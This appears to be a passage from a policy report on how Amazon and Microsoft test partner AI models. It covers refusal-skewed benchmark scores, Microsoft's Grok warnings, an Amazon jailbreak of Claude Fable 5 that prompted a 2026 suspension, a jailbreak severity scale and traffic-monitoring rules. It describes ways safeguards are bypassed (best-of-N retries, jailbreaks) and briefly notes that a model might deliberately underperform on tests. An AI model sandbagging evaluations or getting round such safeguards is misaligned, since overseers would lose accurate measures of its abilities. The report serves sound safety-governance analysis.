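| Fine-tuning to draw out abilities | Nothing, unless the developer permits fine-tuning | Weights or a fine-tuning service |
| Tests during training | Nothing | Access to the training process |

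The knowledge benchmarks are the easiest to repeat. A tester sends the questions through the API and counts the correct answers. The main difficulty is that a model may score highly because it saw the questions in training, and only the developer can check this properly. Nemesys left WMDP questions out of its set to avoid this. The laboratory benchmarks work the same way, though a filter is more likely to block a detailed question about handling a virus than a multiple-choice one.

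The experts needed no special access to question Premier, and they found that it answered many questions it should have refused. A distributor could run the same kind of test on any partner model. But Premier refused or deflected 42 of the questions, so those had no full answers to grade.

An uplift study can also be done without the weights. It needs participants, expert graders and an account that the developer won't suspend when participants ask about weapons. The participants and graders are the main expense. A distributor could spread some of that cost across several partner models by comparing them with the same control group, as long as the public tools available to that group hadn't changed much between comparisons.

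Hacking tests need more preparation. For Nova 2.0 Lite, Amazon connected the model to a machine with standard attack tools and had it work on simulated company networks, first alone, then with added context, then with a human helping. A distributor can build the same set-up around a partner's API, but the filters are the obstacle because they are designed to block almost all of the requests in the test.

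RE-Bench suits a distributor best because its tasks are harmless engineering, which a model has little reason to refuse, and the tester mainly needs tools and computing power. METR still wanted more than test scores. For Nova 2.0 Lite, Amazon gave METR information to help rule out severe under-elicitation and to put an upper bound on how long the company could have used the model internally before release. A distributor can't get this information from an API. Internal use is also the part of the risk from automated research that a distributor can't prevent, because the developer may have used the model for months before offering it for sale.

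Testers can use fine-tuning to draw out a model's abilities and also to check another of Amazon's safeguards, which is to train models so that malicious customers cannot easily fine-tune the refusals away. A distributor can run these tests on a closed partner model only if the developer shares the weights or allows flexible enough fine-tuning.

METR's reviews suggest an easier option. METR based its opinion of Nova 2.0 Lite mainly on transcripts and scores that Amazon supplied. A distributor could ask a partner for the same kind of material before listing a model, without needing access to the weights. The distributor would then rely on the partner to have run the tests well and shared the important results.

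### Why a low score proves little

Suppose a model refuses 80% of the questions on a test, answers 18% correctly and gets 2% wrong. A tester who counts refusals as failures records a score of 18%. If the model had answered every question, it might have scored anything from 18%, if it knew none of the refused answers, to 98%, if it knew them all. A low score with many refusals therefore can't establish whether the model has the ability, although a high score would prove that it does.

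Longer tasks make the problem worse, because one blocked step can end the whole attempt. If a model could complete every step of a ten-step attack but a filter had a 10% chance of blocking each step, the model would finish only about 35% of the time.

In one hacking challenge in the Premier evaluation, the model outlined a way around a program's restrictions, but a content filter stopped it before it produced working code. In several cryptography challenges, it described the right attack but did not carry it out. Krishna and colleagues attribute this failure to the model's safety training "rather than a gap in technical knowledge". If they are right, the low score on those challenges is poor evidence that Premier lacked the ability, and Amazon should have repeated the challenges without the safeguards.

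A tester can correct for visible refusals, but some safeguards are harder to notice. Amazon's filters can "safely modify" a prompt or an answer as well as block it, so the model may have received a different question from the one the tester sent. A model might also deliberately underperform.

Transcripts can help distinguish a refusal from a real failure. In one RE-Bench task, Nova 2.0 Lite tried to copy weights between two language models and failed because their dimensions did not match. Nothing had blocked the attempt, so the failure is evidence of a limit, at least with the prompts and tools that Amazon used.

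If a model scores low when tested with its safeguards on, the distributor knows what its customers can get from the model in that configuration, at least until someone finds a jailbreak or steals the weights.

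## Grok and Claude on Azure: which partner models Microsoft tests

Microsoft tests some partner models before it sells them. In 2025, it held back Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, for weeks, then released it with a published safety warning. Microsoft says it has not evaluated Anthropic's Claude models, which it also offers on Foundry but under a different sales arrangement. The published results for Grok concern harmful content and jailbreaks, not the dangerous abilities that a capability-threshold framework covers.

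### Grok 4's delayed release

Microsoft had opened the previous model, Grok 3, to customers straight away, on 19 May 2025, with a free two-week preview (*Announcing Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini on Azure AI Foundry*, 2025).

Microsoft was more careful with Grok 4, according to *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns* (Warren, 2025), the original press report in The Verge. Warren wrote that the Grok chatbot had posted pro-Hitler messages on X days before xAI introduced the new model. The posts alarmed Microsoft, which was preparing to launch Grok 4. Microsoft staff spent July red-teaming the model (attacking it to find weaknesses), and one source called some of the early reports "very ugly". Microsoft then prepared a private preview for a handful of customers. Warren relied on unnamed sources, and Microsoft would not comment through a named spokesperson, but its later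 publications are consistent with his account.

Microsoft opened Grok 4 to all Foundry customers on 29 September 2025, 82 days after xAI released it (Microsoft, *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry*, 2025). Microsoft described a month of joint work with xAI, including safety tests and compliance checks. It turned on its content filter by default, included it in the price, and told customers that Grok 4 was "not a deploy and forget model". It did not make Grok 4 "generally available", the formal status for models ready for production, until 27 February 2026 (Moneypenny, *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry*, 2026).

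A distributor can stage a release like this without the model's weights or any knowledge of its training, because it only needs control of its own catalogue. But the delay affected only people who relied on Azure for the model. It also applied only to Grok 4, and by the time Microsoft released that model, Foundry already offered two versions of Grok 4 Fast and a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. Microsoft gave no before-and-after results in its release post, so it is hard to judge how much safer the extra weeks made Grok 4.

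### The warnings on the Grok cards

Each model in the Foundry catalogue has a descriptive page called a card. In its first card for Grok 4 (*Grok 4*, 2025), Microsoft wrote that it had found the model "less aligned" than the other models it had evaluated and sold directly. Grok 4 was more likely to produce harmful content and scored lower on safety and jailbreak benchmarks.

Microsoft gives stronger warnings about some later models. On the model cards for *grok-4-1-fast-non-reasoning* and *grok-4.3*, it calls the models "less safe" than the others and says they carry higher risks of harmful content, such as hate or the glorification of self-harm, and of successful jailbreaks. It requires customers to use Microsoft's content filter and a system safety message (instructions the model receives ahead of the user's conversation), both of which it had only recommended for Grok 4. Microsoft warns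 that the two together "will probably not mitigate all the risks" and tells customers to run their own evaluations before putting the model into production.

| Model | Microsoft's published finding | The two safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Less aligned than other directly sold models | Recommended |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Non-Reasoning | Less safe than other directly sold models | Required |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning, May 2026 card | Repeats a finding about Grok 4.1 | Recommended, in text about Grok 4.1 |
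| Grok 4.3 | Less safe than other directly sold models | Required |
| Grok 4.6 | None on the card | Not mentioned on the card |

Microsoft has not maintained these warnings consistently. The safety finding in the May 2026 version of the Grok 4.20 card, Microsoft's *Grok 4.2 Reasoning* (2026), is about Grok 4.1. The card also describes this reasoning model as worse at complex problems than "the reasoning variant", so Microsoft seems to have copied some text from another card.

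Grok 4.6 reached Foundry on 26 August 2026, according to xAI's *Grok 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). Microsoft's model card, *grok-4.6*, has no safety finding or warning. Microsoft says it evaluates the models it sells directly, so it presumably tested this one. Customers can't tell from the card whether the model did better or Microsoft left the result out. Preview status doesn't explain the missing warning, because Microsoft published one for Grok 4.3 while that model was in preview.

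A customer who reads only the launch announcements could miss the problem. In February 2026, Moneypenny wrote that Grok 4.1 Fast "may demonstrate increased risks in safety testing". But *Grok 4.20 is now available in Microsoft Foundry* (Moneypenny, 2026) reported no safety finding, and neither did Microsoft's announcement of Grok 4.6, which the reseller Argon Systems republished as *Grok 4.6 comes to Microsoft Foundry Models*.

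The required safeguards also have limits. A system safety message works only if the model follows it, so it is weakest against jailbreaks. For Grok 4.1 Fast, Microsoft added a safety prompt that customers cannot disable, but a jailbreak could still get past it. The content filter runs separately from the model, so it doesn't depend on the model following instructions. But customers can generally switch the filter off, and the Grok cards do not explain how Microsoft enforces the requirement to use it.

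Microsoft's finding is also only a comparison. Some model will always be the least safe in a catalogue, whether all of them are safe enough to sell or none are. Microsoft has not published the result at which it would refuse to sell a model, which a capability-threshold framework would require it to state in advance. It kept adding new Grok models after finding earlier ones less safe than the rest. Still, Microsoft published an unfavourable finding about a partner while selling that partner's models, so a commercial relationship does not rule out such warnings.

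### Claude and the sales arrangement

Microsoft evaluates Grok because it is one of the models "sold directly by Azure". Microsoft hosts these models, sells them under its own product terms and provides support. Under Microsoft's terms, customers who use Grok must also follow xAI's acceptable use policy, which xAI can enforce.

Claude belongs to the partner and community category, whose models Microsoft describes as "typically validated by providers themselves". Microsoft said in documentation current in April 2026 that it had not evaluated these models.

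In June 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced that Claude was generally available on Foundry and ran on Azure's own infrastructure, but Anthropic still operates the service and processes customers' data. Microsoft's card for a later model, *claude-opus-5*, lists one version on Anthropic's infrastructure and another on Azure's, and keeps the line about validation by providers for both. Microsoft may have tested Claude privately since April, but it has not withdrawn its statement, and the Claude cards contain no safety findings from Microsoft.

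Two models show that this division has little to do with capability. Grok 4.1 Fast Non-Reasoning is a cheap model that answers without working through a problem first, and Microsoft recommends it for tasks such as customer support. Microsoft evaluated it and published a warning. Claude Fable 5 can work on a project for days at a time, according to Microsoft's *claude-fable-5*. When Microsoft announced that model, it relayed Anthropic's explanation that Anthropic had limited what the model would do in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry because of its advanced capabilities there. Microsoft reported no test of its own, even though its Frontier Governance Framework tracks these subjects.

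Microsoft has a business reason for the division. It sells Grok under its own terms and is more directly answerable for it, while Anthropic runs and tests Claude. But if xAI moved Grok to the partner category, the same model would lose its guaranteed review. Lack of access to Claude's weights doesn't justify the difference either, since Microsoft could test Claude for harmful content and jailbreaks through an ordinary API.

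Microsoft can limit access to a partner model it hasn't tested. Microsoft said its default allowance for pay-as-you-go customers in June 2026 was 40 requests a minute for Claude Opus 4.8 and zero for Claude Fable 5. Customers could apply for more. Microsoft gave no safety reason for the zero, and a shortage of computing capacity could explain it. But a distributor could use the same control to vet customers. Anthropic alone decides who gets access to the Mythos models.

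For every model, Microsoft tells customers to run their own safety evaluations, and it offers a tool for this. One copy of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, writes adversarial prompts for the customer's application, and another grades the answers. The tool covers hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content, jailbreaks and copyrighted material, though Microsoft acknowledges that it includes only a limited number of topics within these categories. It has no category for help with making biological weapons or planning cyberattacks, so a customer who relies on it will not find out whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

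### Harmful content and dangerous abilities

A harmful-content test measures what a model produces when a user asks for something it should refuse. A jailbreak test measures how easily an attacker can get past the refusal. A threshold test measures how much the model could help someone do serious harm if it didn't refuse. A model can therefore do well on the first two tests and still be above a threshold.

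When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Sarah Bird, who leads responsible AI products at Microsoft, said Microsoft's red team had found it to have "one of the strongest safety profiles of any OpenAI model". The team had tried attacks that included generating malware and automating fraud. An outside tester disputed the result, telling CyberScoop that GPT-5 was "far behind" other models in a security scan. OpenAI decided to treat the model's reasoning version as having High capability in biology and chemistry under its own capability-threshold framework. Microsoft's and OpenAI's findings are compatible because Microsoft was describing how well the model resisted misuse, while OpenAI was describing how much it might be able to do.

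Bird's statement appears to be about as close as Microsoft has come to publishing a threshold finding on a partner model. Microsoft does not seem to have published a rating on its own low-to-critical scale for any version of GPT, Grok or Claude. On the Grok 4.20 card, Microsoft says that xAI ran the tests of chemical, biological and cyber capabilities and of automated research. Microsoft may have run similar tests without publishing them, but its customers have only the developer's account of these risks.

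### What the safety leaderboard measures

Microsoft also publishes a leaderboard that ranks models by safety. It announced the first version in June 2025 in *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* (Liu, 2025). When selecting models for the leaderboard, Microsoft gives priority to those it sells directly, so the sales arrangement influences coverage here too.

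The main ranking uses HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests in seven categories, including cybercrime and chemical and biological weapons. The score is the attack success rate, the share of requests for which the model produces the harmful behaviour, so lower is better. Microsoft switches off its content filters for this test, which makes it a fair measure of the model's own refusals. But Microsoft sends the requests without using any attack strategies. The original HarmBench evaluation used 16 attack methods, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*.

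One of Microsoft's warnings about Grok is confusing. The Grok 4.3 card refers customers to a chart of quality against safety, which it says illustrates Grok's "significantly higher jailbreak success rates". But according to Microsoft's published method, the chart's safety score comes from plain requests, without jailbreak attempts. Microsoft may have separate evidence on jailbreaks, but this score doesn't provide it.

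Stanford also lists HarmBench as saturated, meaning that models now score too well for it to separate the best ones. The benchmark can still expose weak refusals, but a good score reveals little about how dangerous a model is. Suppose one model could guide a novice through making a weapon but refuses 99% of plain requests, while another can offer no useful help but complies with 30%. Their attack success rates could be 1% and 30%, so the first would rank as much safer, although it would be far more dangerous after a successful jailbreak.

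The leaderboard includes one measure of hazardous knowledge, WMDP, the multiple-choice test that Amazon used on its Nova models. Microsoft reports a model's average accuracy across biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and a higher score means the model knows more about dangerous subjects. Scale AI points out that WMDP measures this knowledge and not the strength of a model's safeguards. WMDP is therefore closer to a threshold test than HarmBench is.

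Microsoft leaves its default filters on when it runs WMDP, which tests knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The filters probably have little effect on the score, because Microsoft says they do not target these subjects. The model's own refusals could lower the score more. Averaging the three subjects can also hide a dangerous strength in one of them. If they count equally, a model that scores 90% in biology and 60% in each of the others gets 70%, the same as a model that scores 70% in all three.

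Scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests are also a poor guide to how much practical help a model can give. Amazon's Nova Premier scored 14 points higher than Nova Pro on the laboratory benchmark ProtocolQA but only two points higher on WMDP's biology questions, so a ranking by WMDP would have barely reflected the improvement.

Microsoft acknowledges that its safety benchmarks can overestimate or underestimate how a model performs in the real world. It could still use WMDP as a quick screen and run deeper tests on any model that scores high, regardless of who trained or sold it. It has not published a score that would trigger those tests.

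## Amazon's test of Claude Fable 5 and the June 2026 suspension

In June 2026 Amazon's researchers found a way around some of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model that AWS had just put on sale. Amazon's chief executive told US officials about it. A day later the government restricted the model's export, and Anthropic switched it off worldwide for almost three weeks. Amazon's framework covers only Amazon's own models, so it did not require this test. The researchers were testing the safeguards on a model whose dangerous abilities Anthropic had already announced, not measuring whether it had crossed a capability threshold.

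### From release to return

Since April, Anthropic had offered its Mythos model only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) names Amazon and Microsoft among the first members. On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a successor. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, went on general sale, and AWS offered it from the first day.

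Amazon's researchers found the bypass that week, and Amazon notified Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, raised the bypass on a call with White House officials, who encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other labs.

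On Friday 12 June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act. Early that evening Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered the company to get approval before giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including those living in the United States and some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. The order was addressed to Anthropic, but customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds lost Fable 5 too.

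Talks in Washington were deadlocked by 16 June. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

### Where the accounts differ

It is unclear why Amazon was testing the model. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a source familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico the government had asked the company for feedback on the model. But two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that the call on 11 June was about something else and that Jassy raised the finding himself. Both accounts could be true if officials had asked for feedback separately. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions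 private. A test done at the government's request would reveal little about whether Amazon routinely checks partner models.

The date of Amazon's first notice to Anthropic is also uncertain. Herrera and Nolan wrote that Amazon notified Anthropic promptly, while Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, called the timing unclear.

At least five companies besides Amazon called senior government officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. A Reuters source in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026) described Jassy as one of several tech leaders who had raised concerns. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, refers to reports that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model. Anthropic's account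 mentions only Amazon's report.

Anthropic and the officials also describe that Friday differently. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., set the 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours trying to get the company to withdraw the model. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the government had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

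Amazon's finding may not have been the only reason for the order. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, but Semafor could not say what evidence the government had. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic was also in a legal dispute with the government over military use of its models. A similar report from Amazon about a developer on better terms with the administration might have had much less effect.

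### What the researchers tested

Amazon's method got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The vulnerabilities were already known, according to Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request.

Under Amazon's framework, the Fable 5 test was a safeguards evaluation, which a distributor can run on a model as sold. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic says finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Nobody needed a maximal capability evaluation to learn that such a model was dangerous, and it would probably exceed Amazon's cyber threshold. Fable 5's safety therefore depended on how well its safeguards held.

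Getting Fable 5 to find known flaws does not show that a customer could reach the abilities that made Mythos 5 dangerous. Amazon could have studied those abilities directly because it had used Mythos through Glasswing, but it does not appear to have published a threshold evaluation of any Mythos model.

Anthropic checked whether the bypass gave attackers anything new. It found that many less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could also write the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models. This test of marginal risk is good evidence that the examples in Amazon's report added little to what attackers already had.

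The check is weaker evidence about what the bypass could have done on harder problems, because a test that Haiku 4.5 can pass does not distinguish Haiku from Mythos. The more important question was whether the same method would have got Fable 5 to find flaws that no other model could. Anthropic said that the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it did not describe any trials on harder targets.

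The exploit code is also harder to dismiss than the rest. In a later post, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. It put finding flaws that other models can already find in the second-lowest category, which Fable 5's classifiers block only in part, as a precaution, and exploit development one category higher, among the tasks the classifiers are supposed to block. Even so, Anthropic described the whole finding as routine defensive work.

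### The officials' case and the critics'

The officials took Anthropic's warnings seriously. The company had repeatedly said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release, and Fable 5's safeguards were the barrier between the public and such a model. Within two days of the release, a company that Sacks called a highly credible and trusted partner of both sides found a way past them. The officials believed Anthropic then dismissed the problem as isolated. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access".

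This view may explain why the comparison with weaker models failed to persuade them. An official who worried about everything behind the safeguards would not be reassured to hear that the first thing to get past them was harmless. One official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats, because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

Moussouris, a former Microsoft security expert who has held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. In her view, Fable 5 had given the researchers help that defenders need from every AI model to keep up with attackers. She accepted that attackers could use the same output but thought it was more valuable to defenders. She also argued that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the problem, because any attempt would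 make the model worse at defence.

About 100 security professionals, including Moussouris, signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised it. Kahn quotes the letter as saying that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". This contradicts Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 is better at them than any other model. If the signatories are right, the safeguards withheld little that attackers couldn't get from other models. But the officials had reason to worry about a wider bypass if Anthropic is right, even though Amazon's examples were harmless.

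Moussouris had the better argument about what Amazon had shown. The officials had a reasonable case for a short pause while someone tried the method on harder targets, but not for 18 days of export controls. Some kind of bypass was also unsurprising. According to CNAS, Anthropic had already reported in its Fable 5 documentation that the UK government's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer autonomous tasks within days.

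### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When it does, the user is notified and the request goes to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic says that in the few cases that get through, the answer may contain some information but not enough detail to help an attacker.

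The figure applies to one technique, not to jailbreaks in general. Attackers can also try again, and if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent. Repeated attempts can also give an attacker away, which is one reason Anthropic requires 30-day retention of Fable 5 traffic, as AWS told its customers at launch.

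The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably benign. Moussouris was wrong, by Anthropic's figures, that the technique could not be blocked, but right that blocking it would make the model less useful to defenders. Anthropic has not published the false alarm rate, so outsiders cannot judge whether the added protection justifies the loss of usefulness.

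Researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic reports that the researchers agreed both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when it issued the order. But this is Anthropic's summary of their view, and it doesn't include the number or type of attacks CAISI tried.

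*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published by the research organisation FAR.AI at the end of July, also provides some independent evidence on the later safeguards. FAR.AI tried to jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but FAR.AI broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. The comparison is more useful to a distributor than separate reports from the developers because FAR.AI tested all four models under identical conditions.

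### Amazon as host, investor and competitor

The episode shows that a distributor can find within days a weakness that a developer has missed. But Amazon found this one after the model went on sale. It could have asked to test Fable 5 before listing it, or delayed the listing as Microsoft did with Grok 4, though either would have meant offering a popular model later than its competitors.

After finding the bypass, Amazon could do little about it alone. Only Anthropic could retrain the classifier. Amazon could have stopped selling Fable 5 while Anthropic investigated, but customers could still have bought the model from Anthropic, Google or Microsoft. There is no public sign that Amazon stopped selling it. Telling the government had a much larger effect, but Amazon did not control what happened next.

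Amazon also had conflicting interests. It earns money from hosting Claude and has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had financial reasons to keep quiet. It also trains competing models and might gain from Anthropic's trouble, although its Nova models were too far behind to replace Fable 5 for most demanding work. Its sales of cloud services to governments gave it a reason to share a security warning early. Herrera and Nolan reported that some Amazon employees joked that the company had "snitched" on Anthropic.

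The published accounts contain no evidence that Amazon acted to hurt a competitor. Jassy's comment that every lab's models concerned him counts against that idea, as does the size of Amazon's investment. But Amazon's mix of interests makes any finding easier to dispute. If it had tested Fable 5 and declared it safe, customers would have had as much reason to question its motives.

Independent review would help, but in June the two sides had no reviewer they both trusted. Anthropic chose Moussouris. According to Kahn, a source told Axios that the administration saw her as a political opponent and that her involvement might have made matters worse.

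On 30 June AWS gave its account of the relaunch in a statement by Amy Herzog, its chief information security officer. AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* says the safeguards are mainly meant to keep adversaries from doing "deep vulnerability research". Herzog wrote that Amazon's AI red team had worked with Anthropic to improve Fable 5's protections, and that the model now offered much stronger reasoning "without giving adversaries significant new security capabilities". She did not mention Amazon's role in the shutdown, say how the red team had tested the new safeguards, or promise to test the next model before selling it. Microsoft gave its customers more information when it published its unfavourable comparison of Grok with other models.

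### Reporting a jailbreak

Amazon had a way to tell Anthropic about the problem. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes both companies, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, which can include jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. But the companies and the government had no agreed procedure for deciding how serious a report was, how long the developer had to respond and when officials should step in. The government fell back on export controls. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

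CNAS proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency set up a permanent process to receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and rate its severity. The government could then choose a proportionate response, from asking for a fix to limiting access to verified users or cutting off the public. Government testers would have their own interests, but they would not be selling the model or competing with it.

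Anthropic has since opened a reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers may tell other affected companies about the same jailbreak, and may publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic does not pay for reports, and the channel does not cover biological or chemical weapons, as AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* points out. Most other labs exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, so a distributor that finds one in another partner's model may have to rely on its business contacts.

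Anthropic also promised to give government partners earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, so they can test both before a broad release. Its announcement contains no similar promise to the cloud companies that sell those models.

### The jailbreak severity scale

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic announced that it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. It published an early version within days, Mitchell (2026) reported on 3 July in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* traces the idea to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws.

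The draft has four criteria, three of which have close counterparts in a scale that CNAS had proposed a few days before:

| Anthropic's criterion | Low score | High score | Closest CNAS criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The jailbreak significantly speeds up experts' work | Unlocks |
| Breadth of capability gain | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack | Universality |
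| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try | None |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public | Diffusion |

CNAS's fourth criterion, depth, is whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in longer conversations and autonomous tasks. This distinction matters for a model like Fable 5, which can work on its own for days.

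Under Anthropic's draft, the assessor adds the four scores to get a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 for an informational finding to CJS-4 for a critical one. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The assessor can raise the result but not lower it. For example, the assessor might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, even if the technique was narrow or unreliable.

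If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak rates CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a well-known flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

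Amazon's finding would also rate CJS-0, based on Anthropic's evidence that weaker models could do everything in the report. The draft's scoring rules therefore include Anthropic's main argument from the June dispute. The argument is sensible, but the officials would have disputed the score. The scale would have made the disagreement clearer without settling it, because the draft does not name an independent assessor. A cloud company could contribute useful evidence, since it already hosts many of the models needed for the comparison.

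The zero rule also makes each rating depend on the weakest safeguards on the market. Once one widely available model will help with a type of attack, a jailbreak that gets the same help from any other model rates CJS-0 because it adds nothing. Attackers' abilities may keep growing even if each rating is correct, so a distributor could not use the scale alone to judge the risk from its whole catalogue.

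On 10 November, five months after the shutdown, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a common CVSS-style scale that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). The scale is probably based on the July draft, since those match three of the draft's four criteria and Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all belong to the Forum.

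## Developer safeguards on other companies' clouds: Anthropic and OpenAI

When Anthropic sells its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models, through another company's cloud, it makes its own safety rules a condition of supply. Amazon's framework doesn't apply to these models, but Anthropic requires Amazon to store what customers send to them and have Amazon staff review some of it.

### Covered Models

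According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a model can qualify as a covered model if its abilities substantially exceed those of earlier models and "create elevated risk if misused". Anthropic had designated six models by November 2026. Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 are on general sale, while only approved partners can use Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2.

Whoever holds the data for a Covered Model must keep prompts and outputs for at least 30 days. Automated systems check them for signs of misuse, and a person may review what those systems flag. The rules apply on Anthropic's own services and on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* noted that the rules overrode existing agreements not to keep customer data.

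Anthropic's reason is that checking requests one at a time misses some attacks. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets through. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* lists state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as other kinds of misuse that become apparent only across many requests.

The label works much like a capability threshold, since a model that qualifies gets extra safeguards. But Anthropic doesn't say what test result would qualify a model, only that it "may" designate one. A distributor therefore accepts rules that the developer can extend to more models. In June, AWS could tell its customers only that the retention rule would also cover future models with "similar or higher capability levels".

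### Bedrock's data-sharing setting

For every earlier model on Bedrock, customers' data stayed inside AWS's systems and the model's developer never saw it. Many companies approved Bedrock in legal and procurement reviews because of that promise, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*.

AWS made an exception for Fable 5. The June version of AWS's *Data retention* required customers to turn on the provider_data_share setting before Bedrock would accept any request for the model. The setting allowed AWS to pass prompts and outputs to Anthropic, and AWS warned at launch that the data would leave its security boundary.

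By the start of September, AWS had introduced a new setting, aws_review. The current version of AWS's *Data retention* calls the old setting "legacy" and says AWS does not share content with developers today, even for customers who still have the old setting on. It doesn't say whether Anthropic received any data before the change.

| | June 2026 | From September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting required for Fable models | provider_data_share | aws_review |
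| Who may review flagged conversations | Anthropic | AWS |
| Sharing with Anthropic | Required | None |
| Time AWS's documentation gives for retention | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |

Bedrock's settings range from keeping no data to sharing it with the developer. Each model has a minimum setting, and Bedrock refuses requests from customers whose setting is below it. A higher setting only permits AWS to keep or share data. For example, AWS keeps no traffic when a customer on aws_review uses Claude Opus 4.8, which is not a Covered Model. A company can also limit the permission to one project or block it throughout the organisation.

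AWS now reviews Fable traffic for safety itself. It keeps all of that traffic for automated checks, and its staff may read what a classifier flags, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Anthropic's contract terms thus require Amazon to monitor partner models, which Amazon's own framework does not. Anthropic, in turn, depends on reviewers it does not employ. AWS's documentation doesn't explain how these reviewers decide what counts as misuse, or whether they tell Anthropic what they find.

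Under the new setting, model developers no longer see customers' data, but this restores only part of Amazon's earlier promise. In November 2025, Amazon could also say that Bedrock did not store or review the data.

### The privacy objections and Anthropic's reply

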